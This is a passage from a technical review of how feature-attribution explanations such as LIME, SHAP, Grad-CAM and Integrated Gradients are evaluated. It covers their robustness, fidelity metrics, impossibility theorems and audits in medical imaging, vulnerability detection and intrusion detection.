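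A worst-case figure depends on how hard the tester searched. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 explanations per search for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. The largest ratio found is a lower limit on the true maximum, so the shorter search probably made LIME and SHAP look more robust than a full search would have. Random variation between runs on the same input has the opposite effect, because it raises the ratio. If two runs of LIME on the same input differ by 0.01, and the tester moves the input by 0.001, that variation alone gives a ratio of about 10.

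Huang, Zhao and colleagues, in *SAFARI*, measure both the worst case and how common bad cases are. For the worst case they use a genetic algorithm:

1. Make a set of slightly altered copies of the image.
2. Score each copy by how far its explanation has moved from the original, and give a negative score to any copy whose label has changed.
3. Choose pairs of copies, favouring those with high scores, and exchange half of their pixels.
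4. Alter a few pixels at random, keeping every copy close to the original image.
5. Repeat until the scores stop improving or the computing budget runs out.

This needs only the outputs of the model and the explainer, so it works on LIME and SHAP as well as on gradient methods.

The second measure is the probability that a random nearby image has a substantially different explanation. Huang and colleagues suggest counting two maps as different if their correlation is below 0.4. Such images may be very rare. If one in 100,000 qualifies, a tester would need about 100,000 random images to find one. Their method, subset simulation, works in easier stages. It finds images whose explanations have changed a little, searches around those for images whose explanations have changed more, and multiplies the proportions kept at each stage. Five stages that each keep one image in ten give 0.1⁵, or one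 in 100,000.

Knowing that a bad case exists matters most when someone might exploit it. A hospital worried about sensor noise would find the probability of a bad case more useful, since the worst case may almost never occur by chance.

### Keeping only unchanged predictions

An attribution explains a particular prediction, so if noise changes the prediction from "wolf" to "husky", there is no reason to expect the new attribution to match the old one. Many studies therefore discard any altered input whose predicted label has changed. Agarwal and colleagues included this condition in their definitions in 2022. However, a robustness score that uses it is hard to judge without knowing how many inputs were kept.

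Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) report that number in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*. They tested four explainers on four image networks with about 70,000 photographs from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They rotated each photograph by 15 degrees, shifted it by 20 pixels, brightened it by half, added noise or compressed it heavily as a JPEG. On average, 34.5% of predictions stayed the same after noise was added and 30.9% after rotation, but only about 1% did after brightening or compression and 0.1% after the shift.

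These rates are low partly because of how the experiment used the networks. The CIFAR-10 images were enlarged thumbnails, and for COCO the networks had a new, untrained final layer, so their predictions there were close to arbitrary. The published rates also conflict. The average for ImageNet is 63.3%, but the highest rates listed for the five alterations average only 41%. The condition is clearly needed, even though the exact rates are unreliable.

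The next table gives the results for the surviving ImageNet pairs. The study rescales rank correlations so that 0.5 means no relationship, and the table converts them back to the usual scale, where 0 means no relationship. The last column is the number of values in both top-100 lists divided by the number in at least one.

| Explainer | SSIM | Rank correlation | Top-100 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
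| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar describe LIME's ranking as comparatively well preserved, but a correlation of 0.16 is weak. Grad-CAM scores far better on every measure, which they suggest is because it is coarse. It computes a grid of only 7 by 7 scores and enlarges it to the size of the photograph, which smooths away small changes. This makes Grad-CAM robust but unable to show fine detail, even when the model relies on it.

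They also found that rotation changed explanations more than noise did. Much of this change may be correct, because when a dog moves to a different part of the picture, a good saliency map should move with it. A pixel-by-pixel comparison counts that movement as a failure. Rotating the map of the rotated image back before comparing would remove most of this effect.

Filtering by label can miss changes in the model's behavior. A probability can fall from 0.99 to 0.51 without changing the label, and a model can compute the same label in a different way, as in Agarwal and colleagues' example. The max(0, x) pair would also pass the filter if the model predicted "positive" only above 0.5. The inputs that pass are probably those on which the model was most confident, so their explanations may not be typical.

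The filter also hides the opposite failure, where the label changes but the explanation doesn't. A scan's label might change from "malignant" to "benign" while the map still highlights the same spot, so the doctor sees nothing wrong. Huang and colleagues searched for these cases separately and found that no explainer was the most robust against both kinds of failure.

### Corrupted medical images

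In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues compared ordinary image damage with deliberate attacks. They trained eight networks on skin photographs, retinal scans and chest X-rays and applied ten explainers, eight to the convolutional networks and two to the transformers. For ordinary damage, they reduced the contrast, compressed the images or added speckle, a grainy noise. For the attacks, they changed each pixel by at most 2 of its 255 brightness levels, chose the changes to lower the scores of the top-ranked pixels, and kept only results with the original label.

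SSIM and "agreement" both measure how similar two maps are, and both equal 1 for identical maps. Agreement is computed by blurring the two maps slightly and comparing how importance is spread over the image in each. The table gives results for ResNet-50 on skin photographs. The model's accuracy on undamaged images was 91%.

| Change to the image | Accuracy | Grad-CAM++ agreement | Grad-CAM++ SSIM | SmoothGrad agreement | SmoothGrad SSIM |
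|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower contrast | 90% | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| JPEG compression | 77% | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Speckle | 73% | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Deliberate attack | 91% | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.62 |

Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, was more robust than Grad-CAM to ordinary input damage but less robust to attacks. A hospital concerned mainly with ordinary damage could therefore reasonably choose Grad-CAM++, while a security team concerned with attacks could choose Grad-CAM.

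The speckle and compression rows are hard to interpret because Repetto and colleagues kept every test image, including those whose predicted label changed. Accuracy fell by 18 points under speckle, so the prediction must have changed for at least 18% of the images, and the explanations for those images should have changed too. The contrast row is easier to interpret because accuracy hardly changed.

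SmoothGrad's scores are almost the same in every row, which is odd because the changes differ so much in severity. SmoothGrad adds its own random noise to the image before averaging, so two runs on an undamaged image may also differ. If those two runs had an SSIM of about 0.62, the damage would have had almost no effect on SmoothGrad. Patel's check, which changes only the random seed, would show whether this is the case.

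Which explainer looks more robust also depends on the measure. On one transformer under speckle noise, LibraGrad scored higher than AttnLRP on agreement (0.80 vs. 0.55) but lower on SSIM (0.45 vs. 0.72). LibraGrad kept its importance in roughly the same regions, while AttnLRP kept more of the local pattern.

### Language models and the other "flip rate"

*Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* compares encoder and decoder language models. An encoder such as BERT reads a whole text at once and passes the result to a classification layer. A decoder such as Llama generates text one token at a time, so the researchers asked it for a label and read off the probability of each possible answer. To explain a prediction, they deleted one word at a time and recorded how much the probability of the predicted label fell.

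They then altered the texts by adding typing errors, substituting synonyms, deleting or shuffling words, or translating them into German and back. They made 64,800 comparisons across six models, three datasets, 200 texts from each dataset, and 18 kinds and strengths of alteration.

| Model | Parameters | Top word changed | Top word changed, same label | Label unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 47.5% | 47.1% | 99.2% |
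| RoBERTa | 125 million | 46.5% | 46.5% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 14.7% | 12.5% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 15.0% | 13.3% | 96.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 11.9% | 10.5% | 96.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 8.3% | 7.5% | 98.5% |

The third column is the study's "flip rate", which can be very different from a label-flip rate. RoBERTa's value is 46.5%, even though none of its labels flipped. A low value is good here, unlike in a deletion test.

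Counting only cases where the label stayed the same barely altered the results, so changed predictions do not explain the gap between encoders and decoders. Model size might explain it, since the smallest decoder has 56 times as many parameters as the larger encoder, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of size and architecture. The encoder results are also hard to interpret without the models' accuracy on these datasets. RoBERTa kept its label even when a fifth of the words were missing, but so would a classifier that gives every text the same label. Such a classifier's word scores would be close to noise, and its top word would change easily.

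Ties may have raised the decoders' robustness scores. If a model is so confident that deleting any one word leaves its probability the same, every word scores zero, and the study's rule for ties can pick the leftmost word. That word would often remain top-ranked after the text changed, much as a constant explanation would. Reporting how often ties occurred would show whether they affected the results.

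Some changes in the top word were also unavoidable, because deleting words could remove the top word itself. The researchers deleted 5%, 10% or 20% of the words, so this would happen in roughly 12% of cases if every word was equally likely to be deleted. Decoders' top words changed in 19.8% of the deletion tests, and more than half of those changes may have had this cause. The encoders' rate of 83.4% is far too high to explain in the same way.

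### Fragile explainers and fragile models

Comparing explainers on the same model and altered inputs shows whether the choice of explainer affects robustness. The language-model study compared LIME and word deletion using BERT on 180 short film reviews. The top word changed in 74.4% of cases with LIME and 58.9% with word deletion, so LIME was less robust, but neither explainer did well. The study attributes the problem mainly to the encoder. However, both explainers work by deleting words and could share a weakness, so a gradient method would have made a better comparison.

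Testing each of several explainers on each of several models is more informative. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) does this for chest X-rays, although it tracks how explanations change during training instead of under noise. Explanations of a ResNet changed a great deal with both explainers, while those of a DenseNet changed less, by about the same amount with both. In Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's tests, the choice of explainer mattered more than the choice of network. Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients differed by 0.21 on their combined score, while the largest difference between networks for a single explainer was 0.09.

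Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, try to exclude the model's fragility from the measurement. They count two inputs as similar only if they are close together and the model gives the predicted class nearly the same raw score on both. Images altered with random noise often don't meet these conditions. In one example, the model misclassified about half of the altered images when each pixel changed by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 85% when the limit was 0.06. They therefore trained a separate image generator for each input to produce images that met both conditions.

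The method was tested on pairs of networks with the same design, one trained properly and one stopped early. On CIFAR-10 the two were 83.9% and 56.9% accurate. An older measure, which compares each input with nearby training examples, ranked Integrated Gradients last for the good network and fourth for the bad one. The new measure ranked the explainers in the same order for both networks. A measure of the explainer alone should do this, but the result doesn't prove that the measure works, because a constant explanation would also come first on both networks. Equal scores can also arise for different reasons.

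SmoothGrad was the second most robust explainer in these tests but had the lowest fidelity. By contrast, Yeh and colleagues found that smoothing the gradient on handwritten digits cut max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and more than halved the error on their fidelity measure. They also prove that smoothing can improve both robustness and fidelity under certain conditions. The two results may conflict because of how the studies measured fidelity. Kiourti and colleagues compare the sum of the removed features' scores with the drop in output. A gradient gives the effect per unit of a feature, so it must be multiplied by the size of the change to predict that drop. SmoothGrad normally omits this multiplication, which Integrated Gradients includes.

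The clearest way to separate the two kinds of fragility is to use a model whose correct explanations the tester can calculate. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) did this with two simple classifiers, logistic regression and naive Bayes. LIME appeared least robust of the three explainers tested, but its scores were closest to the correct ones. SHAP had the best Lipschitz values.

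With such a model, a tester can also calculate how much the explanation should change and count only the rest of the change as the explainer's error. If the lender's applicant earns 40,100 instead of 40,000, SHAP's score for income should rise by 0.005. If a sampled version of SHAP raised it by 0.030, the error would be 0.025. The gradient of max(0, x) would have no error, despite its Lipschitz ratio of 50.

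## What can be proved about the criteria

Experiments have found that fidelity metrics can disagree about real explanations. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three common metrics must disagree for some models, and their general form for such metrics helps explain why.

### A common form for fidelity metrics

In this form, a fidelity metric makes three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. In symbols, an explanation e of one prediction gets the score

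F(e) = A [ ℓ(x, x′) ], with x′ drawn from ν

where ν is the rule for producing altered inputs x′, ℓ scores the model's response to each one, and A combines those scores. The table puts the label-flip test and four other metrics into this form.

| Metric | Altered inputs | What counts in the explanation's favour | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-flip test | Top k features removed | The original class's probability falls below 0.5 | One comparison per input, then the average over inputs |
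| Comprehensiveness | Top k features removed | A large fall in that probability | One comparison |
| Sufficiency | Only the top k features kept | A small fall in that probability | One comparison |
| Infidelity | Random changes from a chosen distribution | A small squared gap between predicted and actual change | Average |
| Faithfulness Correlation | Random sets of n features replaced | Sets with higher total scores cause larger falls | Correlation |

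The label-flip row works only for two classes, because the form includes only the probability of the originally predicted class. With three classes, that probability could fall to 0.4 and still be the highest, so the tester would also need the other probabilities to tell whether the label had flipped. Tests that retrain the model, such as ROAR, don't fit the form.

### Opposite rankings from sound arithmetic

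Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, they rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A model with three features is enough to show such a reversal. Its score is 0.9 when all three features are present. The table gives the other scores needed to compare two explanations, one naming only feature 1 and the other only feature 2.

| Explanation | Score with only that feature | Score without it | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
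|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| {2} | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The set {1} scores better on sufficiency, and {2} scores better on comprehensiveness. With a decision threshold of 0.5, the flip tests give the same rankings. {1} does better on the retention test because keeping only feature 1 preserves the label, while keeping only feature 2 flips it. {2} does better on the deletion test because removing feature 2 flips the label, while removing feature 1 does not.

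This model is slightly odd, because adding feature 3 to feature 1 lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.3. But the two flip tests can also give opposite results on an ordinary rule. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has either a salary and a clean credit record or a property and a guarantor, and one applicant has all four. The explanation "salary and clean record" passes the retention test, since those two facts are enough for approval, but fails the deletion test, since the property and guarantor are also enough. The explanation "salary and guarantor" fails the retention test, since together those facts meet neither condition, but passes the deletion test, since removing them leaves both conditions unmet.

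Shanklin and colleagues' proof uses four features and a score that never falls when a feature is added. The score is 20 with all four features present, and removing only feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. In this proof, infidelity compares each feature's attribution with the effect of removing that feature alone.

| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
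|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation ranks first on each metric. The explanation in the top row reports each single-feature effect exactly, yet it ranks last on the other two metrics. The proof shows only that such cases exist. Experiments are needed to measure how often they occur in trained networks.

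### The best explanation depends on the alterations

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced, treats an attribution as a forecast. If I is the list of amounts subtracted from the features, the attribution φ predicts that the output will fall by I·φ, the sum of each amount times its feature's score. The actual fall is Δ(I) = f(x) − f(x − I), and

infidelity(φ) = E[ (I·φ − Δ(I))² ]

where E is the average over the chosen distribution of I. To find the attribution that minimises this, set the derivative with respect to each score to zero. That gives one equation for each feature j:

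Σₖ E[Iⱼ Iₖ] φₖ = E[Iⱼ Δ(I)]

The solution is φ* = (E[I Iᵀ])⁻¹ E[I Δ(I)], provided the inverse exists. This is the ordinary least-squares formula for regressing changes in output on changes in input. Both averages depend on the distribution of the alterations I, so changing that distribution can change the best explanation.

A model that scores 6 if a or b is present, plus 1 if c is present, outputs 7 on the input (1, 1, 1). If the tester removes a, b or c alone, equally often, the output falls by 0, 0 and 1 respectively, and the best attribution is (0, 0, 1). If the tester also removes a and b together, with all four alterations equally likely, the best attribution satisfies 2φₐ + φ_b = 6, φₐ + 2φ_b = 6 and φ_c = 1. This gives (2, 2, 1), which ranks c last instead of first.

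| Attribution | Infidelity, single removals | Infidelity, with the joint removal added |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 9 |
| (2, 2, 1) | 2.67 | 3 |

So infidelity can give conflicting results. Even the best attribution in the second column has an error of 3, because separate scores for a and b cannot represent an output that stays the same when either is removed but drops by 6 when both are.

Yeh and colleagues show that several familiar explainers have the lowest possible infidelity for particular alterations, or can be derived from the explainer that does. For tiny changes to one feature at a time, the best explainer is the plain gradient. For resetting one feature at a time to zero, multiplying each of the best explainer's scores by the feature's value gives occlusion. The same multiplication gives SHAP for a certain distribution over sets of features. Low infidelity is therefore weak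 evidence for an explainer designed around the same alterations that the tester uses. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge this about their own explainers, which had the lowest infidelity in their main comparisons.

They also ran a more persuasive test, with people. They trained two networks on captioned pictures of birds and frogs, one relying on the image and the other on the caption, and asked 16 people which half of the input each network had used. People answered correctly 88% of the time with explanations optimised for removing one half or the other, but only 47% to 53% of the time, about chance, with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. The optimised explanations probably did so well because removing half of the input matched the question people had to answer.

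### Smoothing and its limits

Smoothing an explanation means averaging it over inputs near x, as SmoothGrad does with gradients. Yeh and colleagues prove that the smoothed explanation's max-sensitivity at x is no greater than the original's average max-sensitivity over the same neighbourhood. This holds because an average of explanations cannot change by more than the average of their largest changes.

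Their result on fidelity needs conditions:

infidelity of smoothed explanation at x ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity of the original nearby

C₁ is small when the model's response to the same alteration varies little across the neighbourhood, compared with the nearby explanations' errors in predicting the response at x. C₂ is at most 1, and it is small when those errors have opposite signs and cancel. If C₁ is 0.01 and C₂ is 0.5, the factor is 0.625, so the smoothed explanation's error is at least 37.5% below the neighbourhood average. If C₁ is 0.09 and C₂ is still 0.5, the factor is 1.25 and the bound no longer guarantees an improvement. The published theorem allows C₁ up to 1/√2, or about 0.71, but this range is too wide because the denominator reaches zero at C₁ = 0.25 and is negative beyond it, where the bound makes no sense.

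Both results compare the smoothed explanation with a neighbourhood average, not with the original explanation at x. The two may differ near a bend in the model, although Yeh and colleagues expect them to be close. At x = 0.5, the gradient of max(0, x) is 1, which correctly predicts the effect of lowering x by 0.1. Averaging the gradient over all points from −0.5 to 1.5 gives a less accurate 0.75, because the gradient is 0 for the quarter of those points that lie below zero. The smoothed gradient is also less stable. Moving x to 0.6 changes it to 0.80, while the original gradient stays at 1. C₁ is above 1 in this example, so the fidelity guarantee doesn't apply.

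Smoothing helps when the gradient reflects small fluctuations in a model that is fairly regular on a larger scale. Yeh and colleagues give a function of a and b whose gradient alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) in narrow bands. At the point (20, 11.9), the gradient with respect to b is 0, but raising b by 4 raises the output from 16 to 18. A heavily smoothed gradient is close to (0.5, 0.5), which predicts that rise. On handwritten digits, widening the smoothing first lowered infidelity and then raised it, while sensitivity kept falling. A tester who chose the amount of smoothing by sensitivity alone would therefore smooth past the point where infidelity is lowest.

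Another theorem in the same paper shows that if a small change in the input changes an explanation's forecasts much more than it changes the model's outputs, the explanation must have a large infidelity somewhere nearby. Fragility can therefore prove a lack of fidelity, but only for alterations of the size used in the forecast. This is why the gradient of max(0, x) can be fragile and still be correct.

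### The impossibility theorem

A refused applicant might ask whether earning a little more would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot reliably answer questions like this without further knowledge of the model. The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- **Completeness**: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over the baseline, the inputs used for comparison.
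- **Linearity**: if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

The theorem also assumes that the feature varies continuously around its present value and that part of the baseline lies outside the range the user asks about. The set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this requirement.

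Three invented models that use only income show how the proof works. The applicant earns 40,000, and the baseline is one person earning 50,000. Each model's output changes linearly between the values given.

| Model | Output at 35,000 | At 40,000 | At 45,000 | At 50,000 | Attribution for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.75 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.50 | −0.5 |
| B | 2.25 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 2.50 | −0.5 |
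| C | 1.75 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 1.50 | +0.5 |

With one feature, completeness fixes the attribution at the model's output at an income of 40,000 minus its output at 50,000. Models A and B get the same attribution, but a small rise in income helps the applicant under A and hurts them under B. Models A and C behave identically between 35,000 and 45,000 but get opposite attributions. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because one of the possible models ignores everything except income.

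Suppose a user applies any rule, possibly a random one, to turn the attribution into an answer. The rule must produce the answer "a rise would help" with the same probability p for A and B. The answer is then correct for A with probability p and for B with probability 1 − p, and these add up to 1, as they would for a blind guess. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a better total across all the models the user considers possible.

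This theorem is about what a user can infer from the scores, and some later papers misstate it. Caraker and colleagues describe it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both properties. Sarpong and Commey describe it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

The plain gradient lacks completeness but does better on very local questions. At 40,000 it is positive for A and negative for B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can always detect whether the output responds to a small enough change. It can't distinguish A from C, because they differ only above 45,000.

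### How much the theorem says about ordinary models

The theorem concerns the worst case, and a bank's model may be nothing like B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study averages over simple models, including ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, with a baseline split equally between −0.8 and 0.8, the attribution is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.78, so a user who infers the slope's direction from the attribution's sign is wrong for about 31% of these models.

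They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 inputs per dataset, they moved single features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether attributions could be used to predict the direction of the effect and whether the feature mattered. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did on the images.

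The test of direction put SHAP at a disadvantage. It assumed that a high score means raising the feature would raise the output, but the sign of a SHAP score also depends on whether the feature is above or below average. The first lender's applicant had a score of −0.5 for income, although a higher income would have helped. Dividing that score by the income's difference from the average, −10, gives the correct weight of 0.05, but the experiment used raw scores. Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its mean, which fits this explanation because no feature can be below its minimum. The objection weakens the experiment but not the theorem, which covers every way of interpreting the scores.

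### Ways around it

The most direct remedy is to query the model. Running A and B at an income of 43,000 answers the applicant's question. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeated queries can detect whether a feature matters with as little error as desired, if there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features altered together. For ten pixels, they estimate that it takes about 20,000 queries to catch over 90% of real effects with no false alarms.

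Knowing more about the model also helps. If the lender guaranteed that its score was linear in income, B would be impossible and an attribution of −0.5 would imply a slope of 0.05. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) generalize this idea in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if the set of models that share both the prediction and the explanation is less able to fit random labels than the set that shares only the prediction. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general but informative about shallow ones. Gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general but informative about those with small slopes and curvature.

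Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations of complex models provide no tangible information unless the developer adds something. That is too strong as a description of practice, because training doesn't pick models arbitrarily from such large sets, but a user who can't say what training rules out has no guarantee that an explanation is informative. The developer could, for example, assure users that the explanation holds throughout a region around the input. This gives robustness a value of its own, since such an explanation rules out more models than one that holds at a single point. Günther and colleagues also observe that fidelity alone is not enough, because an explanation that merely repeats the model's output is perfectly faithful but tells the user nothing new.

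A model can depend on a feature even when the feature's SHAP score is zero. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a model in which the score is zero for every input in the data. SHAP runs the model on combinations of values from different inputs, and the outputs on unrealistic combinations can cancel the feature's effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial study that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect.

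The same paper also proves that if a feature's SHAP score is zero for every combination of the values that individual features take in the data, the model ignores that feature on all those combinations, including the real data. A tester can sample such combinations by shuffling each column of the data independently before running SHAP. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for small average scores, which holds for KernelSHAP no matter how poorly it approximates the exact values.

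Attribution methods can still fail on simple models. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, prove that for any number of features, there are yes-or-no functions whose Shapley values are misleading about which features are relevant. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that scoring features separately fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead. In the model that outputs 6 when a or b is present, a single score of 6 for the pair would correctly give the drop in output from removing both.

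### When fidelity and retraining conflict

Caraker and colleagues prove a different impossibility result. When retraining reorders two correlated features, no feature ranking can be faithful to every model, stay the same across retraining and order every pair. For example, a ranking that always puts income above the debt-to-income ratio is wrong about the models that reverse them, and a ranking that is right about each model changes from one to the next. Reporting a tie avoids both problems but leaves the pair unranked. The authors checked their four-line proof with the proof assistant Lean. The result does not limit stability across repeated runs on one trained model.

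### An unfinished definition or faulty metrics

Shanklin and colleagues consider three reasons why fidelity metrics might disagree: researchers may mean different things by fidelity, share a meaning that leaves some choices open, or measure the same quantity with different errors. They favour the second. An explanation that lists only a salary leaves open whether the salary was enough for approval or necessary for it, and a list of scores can be a forecast, a ranking or a way to select a few features. Fidelity requires an explanation's claim to be accurate, so someone first has to decide what the claim is. The purpose of a refusal letter can help them decide what claim its reasons make.

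The four-feature lender supports this view. "Salary and clean record" correctly identifies what was enough for the decision, and "salary and guarantor" what would have reversed it if removed. Each flip test checks the answer to one of these two questions, so calling either test wrong would mean calling its question illegitimate.

But a metric can fit their general form without being good. A metric that gave explanations higher scores for naming features whose removal changed nothing would meet all of their formal conditions. The form also covers only metrics that evaluate explanations by the model's outputs, so part of the agreement about what fidelity means comes from the choice of metrics to include. Outputs alone may not be enough to determine which pixels a decision tree read.

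A metric can also fail to measure what its user wants to measure. Suppose a tester blacks out a photograph's top-ranked patches to find out whether they supported the label, and the label flips because the black squares look like a crossword puzzle. That flip is an error, not a different view of fidelity. Shanklin and colleagues allow that the choice of replacement value may be part of the definition in some settings and a source of measurement error in others. For a lender explaining a refusal, replacing the applicant's debt with the average debt of approved applicants defines a sensible comparison, but using a value that no applicant could have tests the model on a case the lender will never see.

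## Audits of explanations in security, credit and public policy

Whether a fidelity score is useful depends on what someone wants to learn from the explanation. In software security, for example, a programmer who receives a warning mostly wants to know where the flaw is, and fidelity doesn't measure that.

### Software vulnerability detection

A vulnerability detector labels a piece of source code as vulnerable or safe, often without indicating which line is at fault. In *Beyond Fidelity*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested whether explainers could find that line. They applied ten explainers to seven detectors, using test programs from the SARD database and flaws from real open-source projects.

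Their main fidelity score is comprehensiveness, measured by masking the top k parts of the code. They compared it with coverage, the share of the relevant code that the explanation includes. Relevant code consists of triggering lines and fixing lines, which a patch would change. For example, if a program reserves space for 50 characters and later reads about 100 from it, the line that reads is the triggering line and the line that reserves the space is the fixing line.

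An explanation could score well on fidelity but badly on coverage. On SARD, masking the seven tokens that LIME ranked highest lowered the output of SySeVR, one of the detectors, by 0.86, while masking seven random tokens lowered it by 0.13. But LIME's seven tokens covered only 21% of the tokens in the fixing lines, compared with 15% for random tokens and 86% for a perfect choice.

Cheng and colleagues then retrained some detectors on pairs of flawed and patched functions that differed mainly in the lines that fixed the flaw. They compared explanations on three detectors whose accuracy had stayed about the same. The table gives some of the results with k = 7.

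| Detector | Explainer | Fidelity, before / after | Fixing-line coverage, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal | Grad-CAM | 0.45 / 0.21 | 40% / 68% |
| Reveal | DeepLift | 0.74 / 0.51 | 73% / 80% |
| IVDetect | Grad-CAM | 0.62 / 0.69 | 85% / 89% |
| IVDetect | DeepLift | 0.93 / 0.89 | 70% / 58% |
| TokenLSTM | SHAP | 0.64 / 0.52 | 21% / 34% |
| TokenLSTM | LRP | 0.76 / 0.50 | 23% / 29% |

Across the 15 combinations of detector and explainer, coverage of the fixing lines rose in 10 and fidelity fell in 13. Coverage of the triggering lines did not improve in the same way, and on Reveal it fell for all five explainers. This makes sense because triggering lines appear in both the flawed and the patched versions, so they don't help tell the two apart.

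Irrelevant edits also flipped labels. Cheng and colleagues made 100 random edits to each function, each masking one to three parts of the code. Of the edits that flipped the label, between 43% and 90%, depending on the detector, touched neither a triggering nor a fixing line. These percentages are shares of the flips, so if 5 of 100 edits flip the label and 4 of those are irrelevant, the figure is 80%. *Are We Learning the Right Features?* (2025) used a different set of edits and found that, across five detectors including SySeVR and Reveal, only about 2% of the edits that should not have changed the prediction did so.

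Cheng and colleagues conclude that fidelity is not suitable for assessing explanations in vulnerability detection. This is right if the explanations are meant to find the flaw, but a fidelity test measures what the detector uses, and their own results suggest that detectors often use something other than the flaw. When they repaired flawed functions in ways absent from the training data, the detectors classified only 10% to 32% of the repaired functions as safe. A faithful explanation of such a detector should point to irrelevant code, just as a faithful explanation of the husky classifier pointed to snow. The drop in fidelity after retraining is also weak evidence against the measure, because scores from two different models are not comparable.

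*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found a similar pattern in image classifiers. One training method made the classifiers rely more on the object and less on a misleading shortcut, but the fidelity of their explanations fell. The paper treats fidelity as separate from whether the model relies on the right evidence.

For any model that may rely on irrelevant cues, a high fidelity score doesn't show that an explanation has located a fault. The study's figures are harder to generalise than this warning, because the retraining comparison covered only two types of weakness in SARD's test programs and the study left out detectors based on large language models.

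### Intrusion detection

In *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection*, Subasi, Cree and colleagues (2024) question whether lists of important features help security teams at all. They trained decision trees, linear classifiers and small neural networks to separate attacks from ordinary network traffic. They ranked features by SHAP, by the models' own weights, and by how much performance dropped after shuffling a feature's values. These rankings describe a whole model rather than a single alert.

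On 1.2 million records of 5G traffic, the trees and the linear classifiers had the same top two features, which did not seem to change with the random seed. On a second dataset, where only 0.6% of the 674,463 records were harmless, the top features changed with the model, the explainer and the seed. Changing the neural network's optimiser or batch size also changed SHAP's top features, although the network's accuracy barely changed.

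Subasi and colleagues also took the top three features from one model and trained a new decision tree on those alone. They called the features transferable if the tree scored at least 0.95 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for chance. One of five feature sets passed on the 5G data and four of 11 on the other dataset. They chose this measure because accuracy is misleading on such unbalanced data. A neural network trained on three features was 99.8% accurate, but it flagged 131 of 635 harmless records as attacks and its coefficient was only 0.87.

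The conclusion that feature-based explanations have no tangible practical value for security experts goes further than the evidence. Changing the seed or optimiser produces a new model, so the explanations of the old and new models may differ and both be right. The three-feature test has the same limitation as ROAR, because it uses a new model to evaluate the features. Disagreement between explainers on the same model is more worrying, but without a removal test nobody can tell which of them is wrong.

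Subasi and colleagues argue that the same randomness affects every dataset. Judging by their own two datasets, the size of the effect seems to vary a great deal, so a security team would have to measure it on its own traffic. The team also might not need an explainer, since decision trees, which people can read directly, scored at least 0.996 on every performance measure on both datasets.

### Reasons for refusing credit

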